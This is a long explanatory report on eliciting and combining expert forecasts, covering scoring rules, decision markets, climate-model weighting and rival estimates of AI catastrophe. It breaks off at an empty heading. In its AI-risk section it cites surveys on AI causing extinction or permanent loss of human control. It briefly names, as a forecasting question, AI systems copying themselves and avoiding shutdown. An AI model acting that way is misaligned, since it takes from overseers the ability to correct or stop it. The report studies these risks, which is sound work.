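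This calculation assumes that both experts know the true risk. In a lasting dispute neither does, and the government can't tell from two numbers whether the experts disagree because of their evidence or their motives. It can learn more by asking for their data and models. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end, people can withhold information but can't lie, because others can check what they say. An expert who publishes a model moves towards that end but still chooses which results to emphasise.

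### Paying for accuracy

The government could also pay experts according to how accurate they turn out to be. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment, and is strictly proper if experts expect to earn most by reporting exactly what they believe. One example is the Brier score:

*S* = −(*f* − *y*)²

Here *f* is the reported probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert who believes the probability is *p* expects a score of −*p*(1 − *p*) − (*f* − *p*)². Only the last term depends on the report, so the expected score is highest when *f* equals *p*.

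But the penalty for exaggerating about a rare event is small. An expert who believes 3% and says 5% expects to lose only 0.0004 points. If each point were worth $10,000, that would be $4. The government would have to make each point worth $2.5 million to deter an expert who stood to gain $1,000 from the precaution. Designers of scoring rules also usually assume that experts care only about their average payment. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) notes that it is hard to choose a rule that reflects an expert's real attitude to risk.

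Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes adjusting experts' pay to offset their interest in the decision. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in a park unless rain is likely enough to justify renting a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback from the rental. If the kickback is worth $100, the mayor can subtract $100 from the forecaster's pay whenever she rents the hall. The forecaster then has no reason to favour the hall, and an ordinary scoring rule again rewards honest forecasts.

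The mayor must know how much the forecaster stands to gain, but Boutilier shows that small errors in her estimate can cause only limited misreporting. If she subtracts $80 and pays $10,000 per point of the Brier score, the forecaster will exaggerate only when the honest forecast is within about 4.5 percentage points of her threshold. That range may be tolerable for forecasts of rain, but not for a government that acts when the probability of a catastrophe reaches 2%.

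### When the forecast changes the decision

A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising COVID-19 cases that leads officials to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low.

Suppose the government relies on one expert, who believes the risk of catastrophe is 20% without a precaution and zero with it. The government will buy the precaution only if the expert's forecast is above 2%. A higher forecast therefore reduces the risk to zero, while a lower one leaves it at 20%, so no forecast can match the risk that results from it. An expert paid by the Brier score would do best to forecast just over 2%. The government would still act, and the expert's penalty would be about a hundredth of the penalty for an honest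 forecast of 20%.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that special scoring rules can make yes-or-no forecasts nearly accurate if the forecast has only a limited influence on the outcome. This is impossible in general with more than two outcomes. In the paper's simulations, errors were often larger than 5–10%, which is too large when the threshold is 2%.

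The government can instead ask for conditional forecasts, meaning the risk if it buys the precaution and the risk if it doesn't. Climate scientists do something similar when they project temperatures for different emissions paths. Each forecast can be correct as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's choice. But as *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, points out, nobody can check the forecast for the option the government rejects.

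Experts may have a reason to lie in decision markets, where traders bet on what would happen under each option and the decision-maker uses the prices to choose. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that choosing the option with the best forecast doesn't always reward honesty. Suppose a market gives a sea wall a 70% chance of protecting a town and a tidal barrier a 40% chance, while one trader believes the chances are 75% and 65%. The market pays traders for improving the forecast for whichever option the town builds. If the trader corrects both prices, the town builds the wall and the trader expects to gain 0.0025 on the Brier score. If the trader corrects the barrier's price but pushes the wall's down to 60%, the town builds the barrier, which the trader believes is the worse option, and the trader expects to gain 0.0625, or 25 times as much.

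According to *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, honesty is strictly an expert's best strategy only if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen. A government would then sometimes leave its people unprotected because of a lottery, which would be very hard to defend. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring experts on an observable proxy related to the options' consequences. For an ocean current, the proxy might be its strength over the next five years. The government could then always choose the option that looked best, but experts who disagree about the catastrophe may also disagree about what the proxy shows.

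Another approach is to give experts a stake in the result. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that ordinary scoring can lead an expert to recommend a bad option with a predictable result over a good one with an uncertain result. It proposes giving or selling the expert shares that pay more the better things turn out for the decision-maker. If the price rises with each share bought, the expert keeps buying until the next share costs as much as they think it is worth, which reveals how valuable they expect the recommended action to be. With several experts, nobody should be able to bet against the project, since they could then profit from its failure.

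Shares remove the conflict of interest, but they can't also strictly reward the expert for revealing the probability of a particular outcome, such as a catastrophe. They don't settle honest disagreements either. If each of the three original experts owned shares, two would still advise against the precaution and one would recommend it.

### Rules that work without payment

All these payments require someone to observe the outcome and settle up afterwards. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, point out that this may be impossible if the event is far in the future or its consequences are catastrophic. They look instead for strategy-proof rules, under which no expert can gain by misreporting their belief.

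For a single probability, the economist Hervé Moulin found all such rules that treat experts equally. Each rule adds some figures chosen in advance to the experts' estimates and takes the median of the whole set. With three experts, two added figures are enough if the rule must also respect unanimity. If they are 0% and 100%, the result is the ordinary median of the experts' estimates. If both are 100%, the result is the highest estimate. If they are 5% and 100%, the result is the highest estimate, capped at 5%, unless at least two experts exceed 5%, in which case it is the middle estimate.

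These rules are strategy-proof only for experts who want the group's figure to be close to their own belief. Suppose the expert who believes the risk is 1% would accept much less risk than the government and therefore wants the precaution. Although a median limits the effect of exaggerated beliefs, this expert can raise the original panel's median from 1% to 2.1% by falsely reporting 2.1%, and the government will act.

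Medians also run into trouble when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose three experts forecast how much the sea will rise.

| | Up to 0.5 m | 0.5–1 m | Above 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Expert B | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Expert C | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Median of each column | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| Laraki and Varloot's median method | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The column medians add up to only 95%. Laraki and Varloot instead take the median chance that the rise stays below each level. The experts put the chance of staying below half a metre at 60%, 50% and 65%, and below one metre at 75%, 95% and 90%. The medians are 60% and 90%, so the lowest range gets 60%, the middle range 30% and the highest 10%.

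No expert can, by misreporting, move the group's probability that the rise will exceed a given level closer to their own. This suits a government that acts when a rise above a particular level becomes likely enough. But experts can still manipulate the probability that the rise will fall between two levels. Suppose Expert A falsely gave a 65% chance of a rise below half a metre, without changing the chance of a rise above one metre. The group's probability of a rise between half a metre and one metre would fall from 30% to 25%, closer to the 15% A believes.

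Dietrich and List prove that no rule for combining experts' probabilities can prevent all manipulation by misreporting unless it lets one expert dictate the result or sometimes overrides a complete consensus. If the group's probability for one claim depended on what experts said about another, they could manipulate it by lying about the other claim. The rule must therefore treat each claim separately. If it must also preserve consensus, it has to be a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. But any expert with partial weight in a linear pool can gain by exaggerating, so the only linear pool that prevents manipulation gives one expert all the weight.

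A similar problem affects linked quantities. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts' median estimates are 26 million workers and €106,000 of output per worker, which implies a national income of €2,756 billion. But their median estimate of national income is €2,900 billion. A panel could avoid the contradiction by calculating income from the other two medians, but experts could then manipulate the income figure through their answers about workers and output.

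Laraki and Varloot's median method can also ignore minorities. If two experts are certain of a mild flood and a third is certain of a severe one, it gives the severe flood no chance. Their alternative, the proportional method, gives it one chance in three. With three experts, this method takes the median of their estimates and two fixed figures, one third and two thirds. If the estimates are 0.1%, 1% and 20%, the result is 20%. Averaging gives the same result if every expert exaggerates as much as helps them. The proportional method can also assign no probability to a range of outcomes that every expert considers possible.

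A government can make manipulation harder under any rule by collecting estimates before experts see each other's answers, because the experts then won't know how much to exaggerate. This helps less in a long-running dispute, where everyone already knows roughly what the others think.

### Do experts shade their public numbers?

Experts may care more about their reputation than about payment or policy. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues describe science as a prestige economy in which researchers avoid claims that could make colleagues distrust them. They cite Ross Garnaut, who reviewed climate policy for Australia, as arguing that scientists don't like to stray far from the average view in their field.

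Experts can also gain reputation by standing out. Suppose 200 forecasters all believe an event has a 1% chance, and the most accurate will win a prize. If they all say 1%, each has a 0.5% chance of winning. If one says 20% instead, that forecaster will win whenever the event happens, which doubles their chance of winning to 1%. People also tend to give extra weight to experts who sound certain, so an expert seeking influence has a reason to hide doubts.

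Brysse and colleagues argue that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. The panel's 2007 report projected a rise of 18–59 cm by 2100, but this left out possible changes in how fast the polar ice sheets flow into the sea. Some scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres.

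Low forecasts don't prove that scientists hid what they believed. Several scientists who wrote the 2007 report told the researchers that leaving out those changes was their best judgment on the available evidence. Better evidence that scientists shaded their forecasts comes from Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, who said in an interview that scientists' best guesses were often worse than the IPCC's published figures. But this is one person's account of what colleagues thought.

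Scientists have reason to fear raising a false alarm. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for being too cautious.

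They think sincere caution is also part of the explanation, because scientists demand stronger evidence for dramatic claims even when no policy is at stake. Many geologists, for example, resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too catastrophic.

Other scientists dispute that the field has consistently underestimated climate change. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Alexis Berg of Harvard says that projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. The IPCC's first report overestimated warming, and Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they reviewed only a small share of all climate projections. The studies in the review found no evidence that the IPCC had exaggerated, though sceptics accuse climate scientists of exaggerating to win attention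 and funding. An overestimate wouldn't prove dishonesty, since it can come from a poor choice of models, as critics said of Britain's COVID-19 projections.

A government could test whether experts shade their public estimates by also asking for confidential ones. If the confidential estimates were higher, the experts would probably be reporting less risk in public than they believe there is. If both were equally low, the experts might be sincerely cautious, or they might be right.

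A strategy-proof rule doesn't by itself correct sincere caution, because if most experts lean the same way, so will their median. Dietrich and List note that a group can compensate by using an estimate ranked above or below the median. A panel of nine that tends to underestimate could use the seventh-lowest estimate instead of the fifth, and the rule would still be strategy-proof. But without a track record, it is hard to know how far the experts lean.

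## How do climate scientists combine models that disagree?

Climate scientists use computer models as well as personal judgment, and they can check a model by comparing its simulation of the past with measurements. Experts on unprecedented catastrophes usually lack this way of judging rival forecasts. But a model that matches the past can still be wrong about the future, and models often differ by more than a degree in the warming they project by 2100, even for the same emissions.

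### Where the models come from

A multi-model ensemble is a collection of results from different models that have run the same experiments. The main source of these ensembles in climate science is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Guest post*, a Carbon Brief article, that each participating modelling centre develops its own models, runs a standard set of experiments with the same inputs as the other centres, and publishes the output. Some experiments recreate the climate since 1850, and others project it under different paths for greenhouse gas emissions.

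Modelling centres often run one model many times from slightly different starting conditions, because small differences in the weather grow. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, used 129 runs from 33 sixth-generation (CMIP6) models. The results of such runs differ because of chance variation in the weather, different emissions paths, and differences in how the models respond to the same emissions. Only the last of these resembles a disagreement between experts.

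CMIP takes as many climate models as it can get from the centres that build them. Researchers call such collections "ensembles of opportunity". They aren't random samples, because nobody has a list of all possible climate models to draw from. A pollster who picks voters at random can calculate how far the sample is likely to be from the whole population, but researchers can't do the same for an ensemble. If eight of the 33 models projected more than 5°C of warming, that wouldn't in itself mean that the chance of such warming was 24%.

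### One model, one vote

For years, most researchers combined models in a linear pool that gave each one the same weight, a practice known as "model democracy" or "one model, one vote". In *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) write that this practice assumes the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible and scattered around the truth, and that their spread matches scientists' real uncertainty. They argue that none of these assumptions is strictly true.

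One problem with weighting all models equally is that they share ideas and large pieces of code. Few institutions can afford to develop every component, so they borrow an atmosphere or ocean model from another institution. A popular component is then counted several times, regardless of its quality.

Some models also match observations much better than others. In some simulations the Arctic has almost no September sea ice today, while in others it has more in 2100 than satellites observe now. Neither kind is much use for predicting when the ice will disappear.

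Climate scientists kept giving every model equal weight because the alternatives have problems too. They can't wait until 2100 to check their models, and they disagree about which features of today's climate a good forecasting model should reproduce. Putting most of the weight on a few models is risky. Some scientists also consider it inappropriate for an international assessment to exclude a country's model. Knutti and colleagues suggest asking which models are adequate for predicting a particular thing, such as sea ice, instead of which is best overall. A centre's model may then count for little in one projection but more in another.

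### Weighting by performance and independence

Knutti and colleagues give less weight to models that match observations poorly and to models that largely duplicate others. The weight of model *i* is:

*wᵢ* = exp(−*Dᵢ*² / *σD*²) ÷ (1 + Σ exp(−*Sᵢⱼ*² / *σS*²))

*Dᵢ* is the distance between model *i* and observations, for example the typical error in its temperatures. *Sᵢⱼ* is the distance between models *i* and *j*, and the sum covers every model other than *i*. Each exp term equals 1 when its distance is zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The constant *σD* sets how quickly a model's weight falls as its error grows, and *σS* sets how close two models must be to count as similar. The researchers then divide each weight by the total, so the weights add up to 1.

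The numerator is larger for models that perform better, and the denominator roughly counts how many times the model appears in the ensemble. If a model has no close relatives, the sum in the denominator is almost zero, so the denominator is about 1. If it has one identical twin, the denominator is 2, and each twin gets half the weight it would have had alone.

Suppose model A projects 3°C of warming, while model B and its near-copy C both project 5°C. The distance between B and C is 0.1, and the distance from A to each of them is 1.5. The distance from observations is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B and C. Both constants are 0.5.

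| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Projected warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.3°C |
| Independence only | 50% | 25% | 25% | 4.0°C |
| Independence and performance | 69% | 16% | 16% | 3.6°C |

Adding a fourth model almost identical to B and C would raise the projection to 4.5°C if every model had equal weight, but would barely change it if B, C and the new model shared the weight of one model.

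The result also depends on the constants. If *σD* were 0.2 instead of 0.5, model A would get 99% of the weight. To avoid such overconfidence, Knutti and colleagues use a "perfect model" test. They treat one model's simulated past as the real past, weight the other models by how well they match it, and check whether the 5–95% range of the weighted forecast contains that model's simulated future. They repeat this for every model and look for the smallest *σD* at which the range contains the simulated future about 90% of the time.

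That value was 0.37 with all the simulations included and 0.57 with only one model from each institution. Using the higher value would make the forecast ranges about 20% wider. Including closely related models had made the test too easy, because a model can predict a related model's future climate well even if it predicts the Earth's poorly.

Weighting the models made a large difference to projections of Arctic sea ice. Under a medium emissions scenario, the unweighted models gave an inconclusive range for September ice in 2100, while the weighted models pointed to almost none, with a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres. Knutti and colleagues recommend always publishing the unweighted results too, and returning to equal weights when nobody knows which observations matter.

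### How weighting changed the warming projections

Brunner and colleagues applied the method to global temperature in CMIP6. They judged performance by patterns of temperature and air pressure, by how much both vary from year to year, and by the warming trend from 1980 to 2014. The trend was the best single guide to a model's future warming, but it was also the most affected by chance. Runs of the same model that differed only in their starting weather could produce trends about as different as those of separate models. The researchers therefore based half of the performance score on the trend and half on the other measures.

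| Emissions path | Unweighted mean | Weighted mean | Weighted likely range (66%) | Reduction in width of likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 4.1°C | 3.7°C | 3.1–4.6°C | 13% |
| Low | 1.1°C | 1.0°C | 0.7–1.4°C | 24% |

The figures are for warming by 2081–2100 compared with 1995–2014. The best-performing model had about four times the weight it would have had under equal weighting, and the three worst each had less than a twentieth. The projections fell because several of the models that warmed most had simulated the past badly. Weighting can also make forecasts less reassuring, as when Portmann's weighting of the Atlantic current models increased the projected weakening.

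Brunner and colleagues also tested the weights on 27 models from the previous generation, treating each in turn as the real world and leaving out its direct relatives. Weighting usually improved the forecast, with a median gain of 12–22% on a standard score, but in about 15% of cases it made the forecast worse, by up to about 25%. In the worst case, the weights lowered the projected warming, but the model standing in for the real world warmed more than even the unweighted average. Underestimating warming in this way is the most dangerous kind of mistake for a government worried about catastrophe, and even close agreement with the past doesn't rule it out.

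### Does agreement among models confirm a result?

When several climate models all project that a region will dry out, how much their agreement should raise confidence depends on why they agree. Suppose someone starts with even odds, and each model is three times as likely to project drying if the region will dry out as if it won't. Five models with independent errors would raise the probability of drying to 99.6%, but five copies of one model would raise it only to 75%, the same as a single model.

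Researchers who treat climate models as independent estimates can become far too confident. If each of 33 models typically missed the real warming by 1°C in a random direction, their average would typically miss by less than 0.2°C. Knutti and colleagues warn against assuming independence, because models share limitations that averaging can't remove.

Their formula treats similar models as redundant. Other researchers instead give more weight to models closer to the ensemble's average, because they see similarity as a sign that a result is robust. Brunner and colleagues point out that neither approach defines independence in a strict statistical sense.

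A formula that penalises models for being similar may be unfair to teams that work separately, because as their models get closer to reality, they also get closer to each other. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it matters little at present because most models are much further from observations than duplicates are from each other. Rewarding closeness to the average has a worse drawback for decisions about catastrophes. If only one model includes a dangerous process, its results will probably differ from the others, and it would get less weight as a result.

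Researchers can partly check whether similar results come from shared code. When Brunner and colleagues grouped the CMIP6 models by their output alone, models known to share components always ended up together. They then tested how adding a duplicate of a model changed the weights. When they duplicated a Japanese model with no close relatives, its weight fell by almost half and no other model's changed. When they duplicated a German model with many relatives, its weight fell by about 20% and several of its relatives also lost weight. One model with no obvious connection to it lost weight too, so the method may sometimes treat independent agreement as a sign of shared code.

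Agreement between models is therefore real evidence when their developers made different choices about the process that matters, but weak evidence when all the developers left that process out, even if the models share no code.

### The models that ran too hot

With CMIP6, counting models would have misled people. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2022) reports that 18% of the new models had a sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation. Many of these "hot models" reproduced historical temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly.

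While the new models widened the range of estimates for climate sensitivity, a review by Sherwood and colleagues narrowed it by combining evidence from recorded temperatures, the distant past and the physics of individual processes. The review found a 66% probability that sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 4.1°C, and a 90% probability that it lies between 2.2 and 4.9°C.

The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a very likely (90%) range of 2–5°C. If the remaining 10% is split evenly between the two ends, the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C is about 5%. Counting each model equally would have put that chance at 18%. A government that acts when the chance reaches 10% would therefore have acted on the model count but not on the assessment.

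To project temperatures, the panel didn't simply average the models. The IPCC's account describes the following steps:

1. Take three published methods that use past warming to narrow the models' projections, and average the resulting ranges.
2. Run an emulator, a simple model that imitates complex ones, with settings that match the assessed climate sensitivity.
3. Average the emulator's range with the range from the first step.

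The panel still took an average, but of methods that drew on more evidence than the models alone. Its estimate of warming by 2100 was 0.2–0.7°C lower than the plain CMIP6 average, depending on emissions. The historical temperature record influences both halves of the calculation, so they aren't fully independent.

The panel produced these figures only for global averages, so researchers studying local droughts or heatwaves still had to use the raw models. In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, *Climate simulations*, Hausfather and colleagues urged them to stop treating all the models equally. Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* gives the example of a study that projected a mass extinction of ocean species, based on a simulation in which the world warms by about 18°C by 2300.

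Hausfather and colleagues found that researchers could roughly reproduce the panel's projections by discarding the 40% of models whose shorter-term response to carbon dioxide fell outside the assessed likely range. Researchers can also keep all the models and look at what each one projects at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when it gets there. A model that warms too fast may still give useful information about rainfall at 2°C. Policymakers then need a separate estimate of when the world will reach that temperature.

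In *Climate impact assessments should not discount ‘hot’ models*, a letter to the same journal, Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected to the proposal. Hausfather and colleagues had themselves recommended using hot models to study unlikely but severe outcomes, which is essential for decisions about catastrophe. Suppose a sensitivity above 5°C would cause a loss of 100 and anything lower a loss of 1. If the true chance of the higher sensitivity is 5%, the expected loss is 6.0. Counting every model equally puts the chance at 18% and the expected loss at 18.8, about three times too high. Discarding the hot models puts the expected loss at 1, about a sixth of the correct figure.

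### A separate range for ice-sheet collapse

For sea level, the IPCC faced a disagreement that past observations couldn't narrow in the same way. Some scientists think that as the floating ice around Antarctica breaks up, it could expose ice cliffs so tall that they collapse under their own weight, one after another. Others doubt that this process, called marine ice-cliff instability, would happen quickly or at all. Models that include it can project much higher sea levels.

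In its 2021 report, the IPCC based its main sea-level projections only on processes in which it had at least medium confidence. For a low and a very high emissions path, it also gave a wider, low-confidence range that included ice-cliff instability and the judgments of a group of specialists.

The panel built the wider range with a "p-box", which sets upper and lower limits on a probability instead of choosing one figure. Suppose one method puts the chance of a one-metre rise at 5% and another puts it at 30%. Averaging them gives 17.5%, while a p-box keeps the full range of 5–30%. If a port's managers would raise the sea wall when the chance exceeded 10%, the range shows them that their decision depends on which method is right.

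The two kinds of projection can differ greatly. According to *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025), the IPCC projected that melting ice sheets would add 12–52 cm to sea levels by 2100 under very high emissions, but in its low-confidence projections it could not rule out a total rise of more than 15 metres by 2300.

Separate ranges also make it harder for people who reuse the figures to leave out the disagreement. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* reviews how regional bodies simplify the panel's projections for practical use. Its findings influenced the 2021 presentation, which was meant to preserve both quantifiable and unquantifiable uncertainty.

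This is the clearest example in climate science of reporting a disagreement without averaging it away, but it has drawbacks. Readers may take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely", when it means that the evidence is weak. A single new study with an extreme result can widen a p-box, much as one new expert can change the answer under maxmin expected utility. A coastal planner must also still choose between the ranges, for example by demanding more confidence when the stakes are higher.

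### Can one probability capture what a climate scientist knows?

Even a single scientist may be too unsure to have one definite probability. Millner, Calel and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?* by asking 29 climate scientists to choose between bets on climate sensitivity.

The researchers first asked each scientist for a median estimate of climate sensitivity, a low value that the true sensitivity had only a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had only a 5% chance of exceeding. Suppose a scientist's median is 3°C, and the scientist is equally happy to bet $50 on a higher or a lower value. Betting on a value above 3°C should then be as attractive as betting on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls. A scientist who prefers the sensitivity bet to the urn bet, or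 the reverse, is not acting on a probability of 50% or on any other single probability. The researchers ran similar tests at the low and high values.

The scientists also chose between betting on an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls and betting on an urn with an unknown mixture. Those who prefer the known urn are averse to ambiguity. If ambiguity aversion also explains odd choices about the climate, the scientists who make those choices should tend to prefer the known urn.

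| Choices about the urns | Scientists | Inconsistent with any probability on climate bets |
|---|---|---|
| Averse to ambiguity | 9 | 3 (33%) |
| Not averse to ambiguity | 20 | 2 (10%) |

Of the scientists, 17% made climate bets that no single probability could explain. The link with the urn choices was strongest at the high end of climate sensitivity, where theory also suggests that past temperatures are least informative. A link this strong would arise by chance 4.5% of the time for bets at the high end and 8.3% of the time for all the climate bets. Scientists who gave wide ranges were not significantly more likely to make inconsistent bets, so the width of a range doesn't measure how ambiguous someone's knowledge is.

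Only five scientists were inconsistent, so this is suggestive evidence at best. Most of the 29 passed, but someone who doesn't mind ambiguity would pass even if their knowledge were ambiguous. Millner and colleagues chose one of the most thoroughly studied quantities in climate science, and they expect the problem to be worse for less familiar ones such as the Atlantic currents. They recommend running a test like this before asking experts for ranges instead of single probabilities.

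### The next generation of models

By late 2026, centres were publishing results from the seventh generation, CMIP7. More than 30 centres expect to contribute over five million gigabytes of data. CMIP IPO's *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups* (2026) announced on 4 June that the archive was ready after several delays. At EERIE's seminar *All things CMIP7* (2026) on 16 November, scientists from Britain and Germany presented early results, including some from a Met Office model.

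Several changes should make weighting easier. Simulations of the past now run to 2021 instead of 2014, giving researchers seven more years of observations to compare with the models. A new tool checks models against observations soon after centres submit their results. Centres must also register their models' components before they publish, which should help researchers spot shared parts.

The range of emissions has changed too. The scientists who design CMIP's emissions paths now consider the previous generation's very high path implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. Even if the weights work well, the weighted projection of 3.7°C therefore assumes emissions that these scientists no longer expect.

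Many users still rely on CMIP6. In *What's next*, CGIAR, an agricultural research partnership, advises them to keep using it for operational work until the end of 2026. In January 2027, CLIVAR, an international programme on climate and the oceans, will hold a workshop in Boulder, Taipei and Tokyo to test the new models against historical trends. CLIVAR hopes the workshop will lead to papers before a 15 March deadline for the IPCC's next assessment.

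AI is also making climate simulations easier to produce. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin 2026), a post on the RealClimate blog, reports that AI emulators do well at the short-term forecasts they were designed for. But when researchers used several of them to predict the effects of uniformly warmer oceans, the results differed widely and were mostly unreliable, because the emulators had learned correlations and not physics. They also can't yet simulate how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so they can't replace the models in CMIP.

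AI agents have had more success translating existing models into modern programming languages. One team used them to convert a complete ocean model quickly without compromising its physics. Such translations could let more institutions run good models, but a translation contains the same physics as the original, so the two together should get the weight of one model.

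## Can rival models of AI risk be combined in the same way?

Some researchers want to combine models of AI risk the way climate scientists combine theirs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends running several models with different assumptions and averaging their results, giving more weight to the models that predict better. Climate scientists can do this because their models estimate the same quantities, they can test the models against past measurements, and they can partly measure how much the models have in common. Models of AI risk currently fall short on all three, though some of these gaps are easier to close than others.

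### Do the estimates describe the same thing?

Climate models all report temperature in degrees. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that machine learning has no agreed standard for quantifying catastrophic risk.

The most detailed AI risk models cover deliberate misuse. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the frequency of attempted attacks by the probability that every step succeeds and by the resulting harm. They first estimate these figures without AI, then ask experts how much an AI system with a given test score would change them. The result is an estimate of yearly damage in dollars. Another approach that Jackson and colleagues describe estimates the probability that a cyber threat crosses a limit at which governments or companies should act. The two results can't be averaged because they measure different quantities.

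Even models that use the same units may cover different dangers. Suppose one gives a 1% chance of a catastrophic cyberattack and another gives a 3% chance of a catastrophic biological attack. Their average is 2%, but if the two attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 4%.

Surveys have a similar problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many experts who publish a probability of "doom" don't give a date, and that some mean extinction while others mean a permanent loss of human control. The table compares a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and MIT's 2026 study of 272 experts, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

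| Respondents | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Tournament's AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| MIT's experts | Catastrophic harm, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

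Superforecasters are people with excellent records on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. MIT's figures look much more alarming than theirs but don't conflict with them, because a single large hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses. Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from a Harvard audience that was asked almost the same question as the 2023 survey.

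MIT's experts gave one set of estimates for business as usual and another for a world in which people make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These scenarios resemble the emissions paths in climate science but are much vaguer. Even under business as usual, companies try to make AI controllable because customers want products that do what they ask, so two experts may imagine quite different versions of that scenario.

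More precise questions would help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave about a 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Different groups' forecasts on this question can be compared because it specifies a date, a scenario and a published index to settle the answer.

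### A disagreement that survived eight weeks of discussion

Shared definitions don't guarantee agreement, as FRI found when it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

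Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The most worried sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the other group. The linear pool of the two groups' final medians is 10%, while the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%, so the choice of average still matters as much as it did for the three experts. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how experts in general are split.

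Even the small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. A government should be careful about using such forecasts to decide against regulation, because that decision would remove a reason the estimates fell.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, since both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage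 points to 21.5.

The two groups agreed much more about the long run. When asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The sceptics expected AI to displace humans in 2450 as the main force shaping the future, while the concerned group expected this in 2045.

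Rosenberg and colleagues also traced the disagreement to views that go beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans often drove less intelligent species to extinction. A climate scientist can test a model's assumptions about clouds, but it is hard to imagine a measurement that would show which of these starting points is better.

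### Can track records supply the weights?

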